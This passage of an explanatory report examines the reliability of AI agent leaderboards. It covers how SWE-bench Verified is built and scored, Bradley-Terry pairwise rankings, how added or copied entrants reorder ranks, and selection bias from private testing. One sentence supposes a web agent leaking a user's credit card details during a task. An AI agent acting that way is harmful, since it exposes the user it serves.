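# How far leaderboards of AI agents can be trusted

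## What an agent leaderboard is and how it is built

A leaderboard of AI agents is a public table that ranks AI systems by how well they do on a shared set of tasks. An agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line and reacting to what the tools return. Nearly every current agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, which writes out each next action. The tasks come from a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of problems and a method for scoring attempts at them. Companies quote ranks when they launch a model, buyers consult them when they choose a product, and researchers use them to judge how fast the field is moving.

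Researchers disagree about how much to trust the ranks. Much of the disagreement comes from details of how leaderboards are built, so it helps to follow one row of one leaderboard from the writing of a task to the published rank.

### One row, from task to rank

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks. It is less useful than it once was because the best systems now solve nearly all of the tasks, but its makers and critics have documented it unusually well.

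SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks taken from 12 Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. For one task, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, had reported that a function called kernS crashed on the input (2*x)/(x-1). A programmer later repaired the function and, in the same batch of changes, added a test confirming that this input now gave the right expression. Each task consists of the original report and the code as it stood before the repair. The tests are hidden from the agent.

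Many of these tasks turned out to be unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of them, with three developers looking at each. They scored each task from 0 to 3 on two possible defects, a report too vague to act on and tests that would reject a correct repair. OpenAI dropped a task if any developer gave it a 2 or a 3 on either defect. The screen removed 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI drew the 500 of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder. The kernS task passed because its report is clear and its test checks exactly what the report describes. The developers estimated that 196 of the 500 would take a competent programmer under 15 minutes, and only 45 more than an hour.

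The test harness is the software that sets the tasks, runs the systems, calls the grader and records the results. For each task, it creates an environment by starting a container, a sealed-off copy of an operating system that holds the project's old code and the libraries it needs. The harness then gives the agent the report, and the agent begins.

A language model cannot open a file by itself. It needs a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools and control code that lets it act. Many sources also call this a harness. One of the simplest scaffolds is mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a single tool, the command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and the model writes another. On the kernS task, a typical attempt would search for the function, read it, reproduce the crash, edit the code, try the input again and stop. A run is one attempt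 by one system at one task, and a run log is the saved step-by-step record of that attempt. In Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a leaderboard last updated on September 1, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 averaged 9 minutes 37 seconds, about 1.09 million tokens and $1.29 per task. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write.

Next, the grader decides whether the run succeeded. Here the grader is a program that runs two sets of hidden tests on the edited code. Tests in the first set failed before the original repair and passed after it, so they check that the fault is gone. Tests in the second set passed both before and after, so they check that nothing else broke. The run succeeds only if every test in both sets passes. An agent that fixes the crash but breaks an unrelated function therefore scores zero, as does an agent that never edits a file.

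The harness repeats this for all 500 tasks and averages. If *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the pass rate over *n* tasks is

pass rate = (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*ₙ) / *n*.

Claude Opus 5 came first, passing 485 of the 500 tasks (97.00%). DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came second, passing 482 (96.40%) at ten cents a task.

So Claude Opus 5, in first place, solved only three more of the 500 tasks than DeepSeek's model, in second. Vals AI also breaks the results down by difficulty, and DeepSeek's model did better on the 42 tasks that need one to four hours, solving all of them while Claude Opus 5 solved 38. DeepSeek's model therefore solved at least four tasks that Claude Opus 5 missed, and Claude Opus 5 solved at least seven that DeepSeek's model missed. If either model were equally likely to win each of those eleven tasks, one would finish ahead by three or more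 in over half of all repeats. On this evidence the two belong in one tier, a group of entrants that the data cannot distinguish statistically, although the table ranks them first and second. The table also ranks two models with identical scores fifth and sixth.

Each row of an agent leaderboard describes a system, meaning one model with one scaffold and one group of settings. Vals AI, for example, lists Claude Opus 4.8 twice, in 12th place with mini-SWE-agent (88.60%) and in 16th with Anthropic's own scaffold, Claude Code (85.80%). This report calls each listed system an entrant.

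Other agent benchmarks are built the same way, with different tasks and graders. In tau2-bench, the agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated customer under a company's rules. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that require web search and several steps of reasoning. Terminal-Bench consists of jobs done in a command-line terminal, such as building software or configuring a server. In OSWorld, the agent operates a desktop computer through its ordinary windows and menus.

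### Pass rates and pairwise comparisons

All of these produce pass rates. But some work, such as making a good slide deck or writing a persuasive memo, has no answer key, so nobody can write a hidden test for it. Pairwise leaderboards instead use a human or machine judge, who compares two entrants' outputs on the same task and picks the better one. GDPval-AA, which ranks agents on office work, is a pairwise leaderboard.

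Turning a heap of such verdicts into one ranking takes a statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each entrant a strength score *s* and assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B)).

A computer then finds the scores that best fit the recorded wins and losses. If A beats B in three comparisons out of four, the best-fitting gap between them is ln 3, about 1.1. Elo-style ratings, familiar from chess, use the same idea on a different scale, where this gap is about 191 points. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 points to every entrant would change nothing. Unlike a pass rate of 97%, which means 485 tasks solved, a rating of 1,400 is meaningful only in relation to the other entrants on the board.

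### Who runs the entries and who reads the ranks

On some leaderboards the entrants do the testing themselves. Entrants to the open SWE-bench boards can run the evaluation on their own machines or through a cloud service and then submit the results. SWE-bench marks the runs that its own team performed or checked. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, counted 133 entries on the Verified board as of September 18, 2025. Companies had submitted 74 of them, including the one with the highest score, 76.8%, which came from a publicly traded company. Another 42 came from just five academic submitters. Many entries advertise a product, so the entrant may be measuring a score it stands to profit from. The advantage of self-submission is that anyone with a new idea for a scaffold can get it onto the board.

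On other leaderboards, the maintainer runs every test. Vals AI does this, and SWE-bench now offers a view in which its team tests every model with the same scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. This makes the models easier to compare, but it doesn't show how well each might have done with a scaffold better suited to it. Scores may also depend on the scaffold's version. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent extracted commands from the model's text, while version 2 has the model issue them through a formal tool call, and the SWE-bench team warns that results from the two may not be comparable. The research group Epoch AI also runs SWE-bench Verified itself, but only on the 484 tasks that it could validate on its own machines. AI companies measure scores in-house for their announcements too, using their own methods. A single model can therefore have four or five honestly obtained but different "SWE-bench Verified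 scores" in circulation.

Leaderboard readers are as varied as the entrants, and they need different things from the same scores. A buyer may be picking a coding assistant, a developer comparing scaffolds, and a safety team deciding about a release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that scores on the benchmark had become standard in announcements of leading models before OpenAI stopped reporting them because of flawed tests and contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI also used SWE-bench for a more consequential purpose than marketing. It adopted the benchmark as one gauge of how far its models could act autonomously, under its framework for managing severe risks, and has since written that such measurements feed into its decisions about deployment and safety.

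### Why many-step tasks are harder to score

Scoring a question-answering test is mostly routine, because the model gives one response to each question and a program compares it with the answer key. Nearly every part of this process is less fixed for agents.

A task rarely has a single right answer. Two programmers can fix the same bug with different code, so the grader has to check what the code does. A test can easily require a detail that is not in the task description. OpenAI's screeners found one SWE-bench task that an agent could pass only by reproducing the exact wording of a warning message, which the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the agent could not see.

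Small differences also compound over a long run. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a single error fails it. A system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of its runs, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time finishes about 61%. Real agents notice and repair some of their errors, so the actual effect is smaller, but a minor fault in a scaffold or a slightly clumsy tool can still change a pass rate far more than one would expect.

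The test environment can also vary for reasons unrelated to the agent. Browsers crash and live websites change. In customer-service benchmarks, a second language model usually plays the customer, and its replies differ between runs. The model being tested can change too. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that some providers replaced the model behind an unchanged name without notice.

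Finally, the end state doesn't show how the agent got there. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a web benchmark gives zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks the user's credit card details along the way, although an employer would consider the leak worse.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor, Stroebl and their co-authors, a team led from Princeton University, built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) to make models easier to compare. Before HAL, this was nearly impossible on most agent benchmarks. Only two of the nine benchmarks the team chose had been run with the same scaffold on four or more of the models it selected.

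The team's solution was a common test harness. A scaffold only needs to provide one Python function that takes a task and returns a response. The harness starts the scaffold in an isolated environment, spreads the work over hundreds of rented virtual machines, logs every model call and its price, and passes the result to the benchmark's own scoring procedure. Evaluations that used to take weeks now took hours. Because the scaffold and the benchmark no longer share code, a researcher can change the model without changing the scaffold, or vice versa.

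For the October 2025 paper, the team carried out 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover web navigation, programming, scientific research and customer service. They include GAIA, the airline tasks of TAU-bench (the predecessor of tau2-bench) and a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified that is cheaper to run, according to Princeton University's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*. Cost shaped the design throughout. One pass averaged $13 for the cheapest benchmark and over $450 for the most expensive, and the team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the most expensive one because it expected a bill of around $20,000. Cost limits agent leaderboards generally. Few maintainers can pay to repeat every run ten times, although doing so would settle many doubts.

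HAL lists cost beside accuracy, and its team plots the two against each other. The systems with the best accuracy for a given budget form a Pareto frontier, and any system below it costs more than necessary for its accuracy. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. A table sorted by accuracy alone doesn't show these differences in cost. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, one system cost $171 and another $1,577, and their accuracy differed by two percentage points.

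HAL kept growing after the paper. The project's public site, Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, lists 26,597 runs, and *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyzes a larger set of 29,923 runs covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. Only nine of those models appear on every benchmark. The Princeton team has paused adding new models in order to study how dependably agents behave, so HAL's rankings don't cover the newest systems. Its published run logs remain useful to outsiders. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) uses them to identify errors in HAL itself, which the maintainers reproduced and disclosed.

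### Validity and reliability

A leaderboard can mislead even when its scores are calculated correctly, if they measure the wrong thing. Psychologists ran into this problem long ago with tests of intelligence and personality, and writers on AI benchmarks have borrowed their vocabulary.

A construct is a quality that nobody can measure directly, such as mathematical reasoning or skill at software engineering. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. One way to check it is to see whether scores on several tests of the same construct correlate more closely with each other than with scores on tests of other constructs. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces this approach to work by Cronbach and Meehl in 1955.

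Content validity is the narrower question of whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the construct. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are repairs to 12 Python projects, and each repair starts from a written report. Someone who takes the score as a measure of "software engineering" assumes that skill at working in other languages, designing new systems and talking with users about what they want either matters little or correlates with skill at repairs. It may correlate, but that is a matter of predictive validity, which is how well ranks on a test predict ranks on tasks outside it. A test with poor coverage can still predict well, as a short vocabulary quiz can predict school grades, so weak content validity is a reason to check a leaderboard's predictions but doesn't show that they are wrong.

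How carefully do the makers of benchmarks attend to any of this? Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the evidence on language-model benchmarks. They began with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, narrowed them by keyword and with the help of a language model, and had 29 experts read and code the 445 that remained. Their main figures are these:

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
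|---|---|
| Defined the quality to be measured | 78.2% |
| Used exact matching against a key, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

Of the definitions the benchmarks gave, 47.8% were of contested concepts, which have many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their tasks only from datasets that were easy to get. The most worrying figure for anyone who reads rankings is that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, because without an estimate of uncertainty a reader can't tell whether a lead is real or due to chance.

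The review is limited evidence about agent leaderboards. It covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks up to 2024, most of which have nothing to do with agents, and it leaves out those that companies released without a conference paper. The experts' judgments were only moderately consistent. On 46 articles that two of them coded separately, agreement beyond chance averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The review records what authors did and reported, and a benchmark may rank systems in a sensible order even if its authors never mention validity.

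Reliability is separate from validity, and it has two meanings here that are easily confused. A ranking is reliable if repeating the measurement under comparable conditions would produce the same order. An agent is reliable if it succeeds consistently and predictably when it repeats a task or meets small changes. For example, two agents might each pass half of a 500-task benchmark, one by passing the same 250 tasks every time and the other by having an even chance on every task in every run. The second agent has only a 1 in 16 chance of completing any given task four times in a row. Their pass rates would still be about the same, and a third agent that passes 80% of the tasks would rank above both in practically every repeat. The ranking would therefore be highly reliable in placing the third agent first, but it would give no information about which of the other two a business could depend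 on.

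## How the set of entrants changes a ranking

A pass rate depends only on a system's own runs, so adding a new system to SWE-bench Verified doesn't change the existing scores. But on a pairwise leaderboard, an entrant's score comes from its record against the other entrants. A newcomer changes that record and can reverse the order of two systems already on the board.

### How a third entrant can reverse the order of two others

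The Bradley-Terry formula gives the chance that A beats B from their two scores alone. A third entrant, C, can still affect those scores, because each entrant has a single score that must account for all of its results, including those against C. The best-fitting scores make each entrant's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair has met equally often, more wins always means a higher score, so the ranking is the order of average win rates. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, and warn that it may not hold when some pairs meet more often than others.

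In voting theory, a method satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if the order of A and B depends only on how those two compare, so that adding or removing C can't change it. Ranking by average win rate doesn't satisfy this. Suppose A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. With only A and B on the board, A leads. Once C joins, with equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, A's average win rate is (55 + 60) / 2 = 57.5% and B's is (45 + 90) / 2 = 67.5%, so B leads. An exact copy of C, which splits its comparisons with C evenly and does just as well as C against the others, widens the gap further:

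| Entrants | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Leader, and lead in Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55.0% | 45.0% | A, by 35 |
| A, B and C | 57.5% | 67.5% | B, by 51 |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 58.3% | 75.0% | B, by 101 |

Agents could easily produce results like these. For example, A might do excellent work in 60% of its runs and deliver nothing in the rest, while B's work is always decent and C's always poor. A would then beat C 60% of the time and beat B slightly less often. A single strength score can't describe A's performance. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's narrow edge over B and B's 90% record against C imply that A beats C about 92% of the time. If the results had fitted the model exactly, A would have stayed ahead after C joined.

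The first reversal may not be a fault. Adding C showed that even a poor rival often beats A, and many buyers would prefer B for that reason. The effect of the copy is much harder to defend, because the copy doubles B's lead without adding information about any agent.

### GDPval-AA and its fixed reference point

The company Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, the office-work leaderboard mentioned earlier. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the leaderboard uses 220 tasks from OpenAI's GDPval dataset, covering 44 occupations. In one task, the agent plays the role of a touring band's sound technician and has to produce a one-page stage plot as a PDF.

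Every model attempts each task once in the same scaffold, Stirrup, which lets it search the web, read pages, run code and submit files. A judge, which is a language model drawn from a panel of three, then ranks two models' anonymized submissions for the same task. Artificial Analysis fits Crowd-BT, a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges, to the verdicts. In the usual form of Crowd-BT, if an entrant should win 90% of its comparisons and the judge gets 5% of verdicts backwards, the expected share of recorded wins is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86%.

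Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first at 1866, Meta's Muse Wonder Full second at 1857 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro third at 1856, each give or take about 26 points. On the usual Elo scale, a 9-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons. The intervals of the entrants ranked second to sixth all overlap the leader's.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so Artificial Analysis has to fix the scale. It sets one entrant, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at its maximum setting, to 1600 and expresses every other rating relative to it. If it instead held the average of all entrants constant, every older rating would fall whenever a group of strong models joined. Fixing one entrant prevents this, so a rating of 1866 always means 266 points above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at that setting.

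Anchoring, however, adds the same number to every rating, so it has no effect on ranks. If A is pinned at 1000 in the example above, B's rating is 965 without C, 1051 with C, and 1101 with C and its copy, so B still moves from below A to above it. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) notes that anchoring doesn't affect ranks on the chat leaderboard Chatbot Arena, which pins an old Mixtral model at 1,114. Artificial Analysis introduced its present anchor and Crowd-BT in the same update, and reports that the order stayed largely the same. Any change in the order must have come from the new fit.

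GDPval-AA also has entrants that resemble copies. Four Anthropic models hold eight of the top fifteen places because each is listed at two effort settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts. The two settings of a model differ by 26 to 96 points, and both rows are useful to readers, but each extra row gives every other entrant another opponent much like one it already faces.

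Artificial Analysis no longer counts GDPval-AA toward its overall Intelligence Index, but another agent benchmark with pairwise judging, AA-Briefcase, makes up 15% of the index. For the index, the company freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model, so later entrants can't change that rating. However, two models added months apart will have faced different opponents.

### Removing and copying entrants in real data

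The published tests of these effects mostly use chat votes. On Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Because the votes are on single answers rather than long runs with tools, the tests give more direct evidence about the ranking method than about agent leaderboards.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 100,000 such votes on 55 models. They suspected that Bradley-Terry leaderboards would share the weaknesses of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. They first removed whole families of models, such as all the Claude models, and checked how the order of the remaining models changed. Removing one family could move another model by one to four places. The Claude family had the strongest effect,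 probably because its best model took part in 14,000 comparisons, more than any other model.

Removing thousands of votes always causes some movement, so the team also removed equal numbers of votes at random. Random removal accounted for only part of the movement. For 38% of the models they removed one at a time, removing the model moved another model further than removing the same number of votes at random did.

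For each model, they then looked for the entrant whose duplication would help it most, added up to ten copies of that entrant with identical results, and refitted the scores. Most gains were between one and seven places, but the largest was 15, from 19th place to fourth. Models just below a group with close scores moved most easily, because a small change in score took them past several rivals. The method was designed to find worst cases. In the team's tests, the amount of interference needed for a given shift grew roughly in proportion to the number of votes, and Arena's main text leaderboard has over five million, far more than this dataset.

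Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, repeated the removal test on several datasets. For each dataset, they estimated which entrant most influenced the overall ranking, deleted it with all its comparisons, and refitted the rest. The table gives six of their seven results and omits the one for a dataset of ten tennis players.

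| Dataset | Share of comparisons removed | Entrants that moved | Largest move | Changes in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places | 5 |
| Chatbot Arena prompts, model as judge | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places | 4 |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places | 4 |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places | 0 |
| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | none | 0 |
| NBA basketball, 50 teams | 0.5% | 27 | 13 places | 6 |

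WebDev Arena, where people vote on web applications written by models, is the closest of these to agent work. The removal changed four of its top ten positions, but no entrant moved more than two places. It also deleted nearly a quarter of the votes, and losing that many would have changed some close ranks whichever entrant was removed. The MT-Bench ranking didn't change. MT-Bench compares only six models, on 80 carefully written questions with expert judges, and the gaps between its models are wide. The basketball result suggests that the problem comes from the ranking method and has little to do with chatbots.

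First place can even depend on how a leading model did against much weaker ones. Huang and colleagues removed votes instead of entrants, looking for the smallest set whose removal would change the leader. Removing two of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. In those two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

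The same search changed the leader on WebDev Arena with 18 of 10,501 votes (0.17%) and on Search Arena, which compares models that search the web, with 61 of 24,469 (0.25%). On MT-Bench, it took 92 of 3,355 (2.7%). The search is approximate, so these counts are upper limits. Oyarhoseini and colleagues' version of the search needed 179 votes on WebDev Arena, about ten times as many.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound, because they reflect the most damaging votes anyone could find. Losing two random votes would almost never matter. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues made 30 random changes to the Chatbot Arena data, the overall order barely changed. The two-vote result does show that the top two models belonged in one tier. Rankings are much harder to overturn under a stricter criterion, which requires the lower model's whole uncertainty interval to end up above the other's. Around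 12th place on WebDev Arena, removing three votes swapped two neighbors, but meeting the stricter criterion took 342. Across the researchers' tests, the stricter criterion required 13 times as many changes on average.

### Why copies can help even when the formula fits

A third entrant can reverse the order in the A, B and C example because the results don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Hays and colleagues proved that a developer would often gain from entering copies even if the model fitted perfectly. Each copy receives its own random set of votes, so a developer with two copies on the board can point to the luckier one. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. A copy is also a new opponent for everyone else, which may help or hurt its developer, but they show that this effect is small when there are many votes and many entrants.

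In the simplest case, *n* developers each submit one equally good model, so each has a 1/*n* chance of finishing first. If one developer submits *k* copies of its model, its chance rises to *k* / (*k* + *n* − 1). With ten developers and five copies, that chance is 36% instead of 10%.

To estimate realistic effects, the researchers treated Arena's published scores on January 1, 2026 as the models' true strengths and simulated new votes from them. They then added one to five copies of each model in turn and recorded the rank of the best copy. Adding a single copy raised some models by seven places or more. The gains were largest in the coding, expert and multi-turn categories, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, and much smaller in the main text category. Models at the very top and bottom gained almost nothing because fewer rivals have scores close to theirs. Scores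 elsewhere in the table are close together. At the time, the first-ranked model won only 58% of its comparisons with the 20th.

Something similar happened on the live site when Singh, Nan and colleagues submitted identical copies of models to Arena for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). One copy finished several places above another. Their uncertainty intervals overlapped, so anyone who checked the intervals would have treated the copies as tied, but Arena's ranks didn't allow ties.

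### Ranking methods that resist copies

Some elections have the same problem. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and political scientists have documented that factions there gained by nominating extra candidates. The tactic seems to work far less well in Nauru, which uses a version that gives a voter's first choice 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Fleisig and colleagues adapted Nauru's rule to the Bradley-Terry model by giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This reduced the most that ten copies could raise a model from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain hardly changed, going from 2.74 places to 2.81.

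Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank as a remedy for the lottery-ticket effect. Each developer must rank its own models in advance. The leaderboard then fits the scores as usual, except that no model may score higher than one its developer ranked above it. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model, and they happen to score 1,420 and 1,400. The scores stand if the developer ranked the luckier copy first, but both copies end up at 1,400 if it ranked the other one first. Either way, the developer's best score is that of the copy it ranked first, so entering the second copy gives it no extra chance at a high score.

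In simulations where developers ranked their own models correctly, this method removed nearly all of the gain from copying, although a few models could still rise by about two places. It also brought the whole ranking closer to the true order, even when developers made moderate mistakes about their own models. But a developer can have reasons to misreport. For example, if it cares most about how it ranks among openly downloadable models, it may list its open model above a slightly better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't lower the open model's rank. The simple version of the method also assumes that everyone submits at once. On a live leaderboard, a developer could keep entering new copies and ranking each above the last until one did well.

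Others have changed what the rating measures. In *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) treat evaluation as a game in which one player picks a prompt and two others pick models. They rate each model at the game's equilibrium, a point at which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. They choose the equilibrium so that copies of a model share the weight a single copy would have had, which means adding a copy leaves the ratings unchanged. The resulting ratings are much harder to explain than an average win rate.

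A method that is immune to copies in theory can still rank agents inaccurately when data are limited. In *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026) simulated eight agents with a known true order on 50 tasks and measured how well different methods recovered that order over 10,000 rounds of comparisons. Their error measure runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both whether a method finds the right top three and whether it puts them in the right order. They then added eight near-copies of randomly chosen agents and scored only the order of the original eight.

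| Method | Error with 8 agents | Error with 8 near-copies added |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| Elo, fitted to all results | 0.009 | 0.017 |
| Ranked Pairs | 0.020 | 0.039 |
| Nash averaging | 0.124 | 0.178 |

Ranked Pairs is a voting rule whose winner, in an ordinary election, doesn't change when clones enter. Nash averaging is an older game-theoretic rating with a similar guarantee. Both did worse than Elo, with and without the copies. Part of the increase in every row probably comes from spreading the same number of comparisons over twice as many agents. The agents were simulated score distributions, so the test is little guide to how often real systems produce awkward results like A's. It still helps put the Arena findings in proportion, because randomly chosen copies did modest damage, while the copies that moved a model 15 places were the most favorable that Fleisig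 and colleagues could find.

### How much carries over from chat votes to agents

The arithmetic of average win rates applies to any pairwise leaderboard, whatever tasks its entrants perform. The sizes of the effects probably don't carry over from a chat arena to GDPval-AA, which differs in several relevant ways.

GDPval-AA's entrants are further apart than Arena's. The 136-point gap between first and 15th place implies that the leader would win about 69% of comparisons, before allowing for judges' errors, whereas Arena's leader won 58% against a model in 20th place. A small disturbance should therefore move a GDPval-AA entrant past fewer rivals. Using language models as judges is not an obvious disadvantage. Huang and colleagues compared human and model judges on two chat datasets and found neither kind of ranking consistently more fragile.

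The small number of independent tests is a weakness of GDPval-AA, though. A chat arena gets a new prompt and new answers with nearly every vote. On GDPval-AA, each model produces one set of files for each of 220 tasks, and every comparison on a task reuses those files. An agent that happens to submit a broken spreadsheet will lose most comparisons on that task, however many the maintainer collects. More comparisons make the judging more precise, but they don't show what the agent would have done on a second attempt.

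### Selection on pass-rate leaderboards

Ordinary pass rates satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, but some other scoring rules do not. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. One of the rules they tried gives each run its percentile among a pool of runs on the same task. Under that rule, adding or removing models reversed the order of up to a third of all pairs of models. A percentile measures how many other runs a run beats, so newcomers can affect the ranking, as C did in the worked example. Comparing every run with a fixed pool of old runs would prevent this, although the choice of pool would still affect the order.

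Even with ordinary pass rates, first place only means first among the systems on the board. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard left Claude Opus 4.1 out of its most expensive benchmark because of cost, and Artificial Analysis withholds results affected by persistent failures of a provider's service. These gaps can hide a strong system, but they don't systematically bias the remaining scores upward. Self-submission is more of a problem because entrants can keep scores they dislike private. When they do, the published scores are a favorable selection of those measured.

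*The Leaderboard Illusion* made private testing on Arena a public controversy. Singh and colleagues argued that Arena let some companies test several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the best, gave some companies more data, and retired models without notice. Arena's operators disputed the paper, replying that every developer was welcome to submit models for testing and that a company that chose to test fewer had not been treated unfairly. Fleisig and colleagues say the extent of the problem is still debated.

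If a company tests ten variants privately and releases the best, it may well have found a better model, which is a legitimate use of testing, but it may also have picked one that got lucky in the private test votes. Hays and colleagues point out that this luck gives no lasting advantage if the public rank is based only on new votes collected after release. The company would still benefit from having chosen a better variant.

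A fixed agent benchmark usually has no equivalent of those new votes. Anyone can download the SWE-bench tasks and test as many variants as they can afford without the maintainer knowing. If they submit the best result, the published score comes from the same runs they used to choose the variant.

How large the resulting error is can be worked out for a simple case. Suppose a system's true pass rate is 78% on a benchmark of 500 tasks. If each task is an independent draw, the standard error of one measured pass rate is

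√(0.78 × 0.22 / 500) = 0.0185, or 1.85 percentage points.

Suppose a team makes ten equally good, independent entries and reports the best. On average, the highest score is about 1.5 standard errors above the true rate, or about 2.8 points here. The team can therefore expect to report 80.8% (404 tasks) for a system that solves 78% (390 tasks). With two entries, the best score is about one point too high on average, and with 50 it is about four points too high. If the maintainer tested the winning entry again, its expected score would be 78%.

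This calculation exaggerates the effect, because real entries face the same 500 tasks. The system may always solve the easiest tasks and never solve the hardest, so chance affects only the tasks in between. Suppose it always solves 340 tasks, always fails 60, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 100. Its average is still 78%, but the standard deviation drops to 1 point, and the best of ten entries would be expected to score about 1.5 points above the average. If every task always came out the same way, ten identical entries would all score the same. Variants with different prompts or tools will usually disagree on more tasks than exact copies do, but then some of the winner's lead may also be real.

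An excess of 1.5 points is still large on a crowded leaderboard. Dong and colleagues found that adjacent entries near the top of SWE-bench Verified are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Readers can allow for repeated entries that are published, such as the 42 SWE-bench entries from five academic submitters, but they can allow for unpublished attempts only if the entrant reports how many there were.

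## How the choice and scoring of tasks changes a ranking

A ranking depends on which tasks the benchmark's makers chose, how much weight they gave each one and how they defined success, even if the list of entrants never changes and nobody hides an unlucky run. SWE-bench and several other leaderboards publish each entrant's result on every task, so researchers can recompute the rankings under different choices without running any agents.

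### What a score estimates

The pass rate on SWE-bench Verified estimates an agent's success rate on repair tasks from the benchmark's 12 projects, in the same proportions. A buyer whose programmers work on a different mix of code needs to know the success rate on that mix, and a different agent may do best on it.

Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, sets out a procedure for checking whether a lead survives such a change. It begins by dividing the tasks into kinds, for example by project, and computing each agent's pass rate on each kind. If *p*₁, *p*₂, … are those pass rates and *w*₁, *w*₂, … are the shares of each kind in the mix that the buyer cares about, adding up to 1, then

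reweighted score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*p*ₖ.

Here is a made-up case with two kinds of task:

| Agent | Web tasks | Database tasks | Score if 80% are web tasks | Score if 50% are web tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 60% | 79.2% | 72.0% |
| B | 80% | 66% | 77.2% | 73.0% |

A leads on the first mix and B on the second, although neither agent has changed.

The calculation works only if both agents have attempted every kind of task in the chosen mix. In AgentRewardBench, a set of web-agent runs that experts have graded, one of the four agents, based on the model Llama 3.3, has no runs on tasks that involve images. Reweighting can't make up for missing runs, so Huang leaves those tasks out for every agent and compares all four on a narrower mix.

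Huang counts one agent as better than another only if the 95% uncertainty interval for the reweighted difference between them excludes zero and the difference is at least 2 percentage points. The 2-point margin is a convention for ignoring differences too small to matter, and Huang would replace it where the real cost of switching agents is known.

Finally, Huang computes how far the mix would have to shift to erase the lead. In the example, the agents tie at 74.4% when web tasks make up 60% of the mix, so moving 20 percentage points of weight from web to database tasks erases the lead. If A led on both kinds of task, no mix could put B ahead. The size of the required shift is useful to a buyer who knows only roughly what work the agent will do.

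### SWE-bench Verified with equal weight for each project

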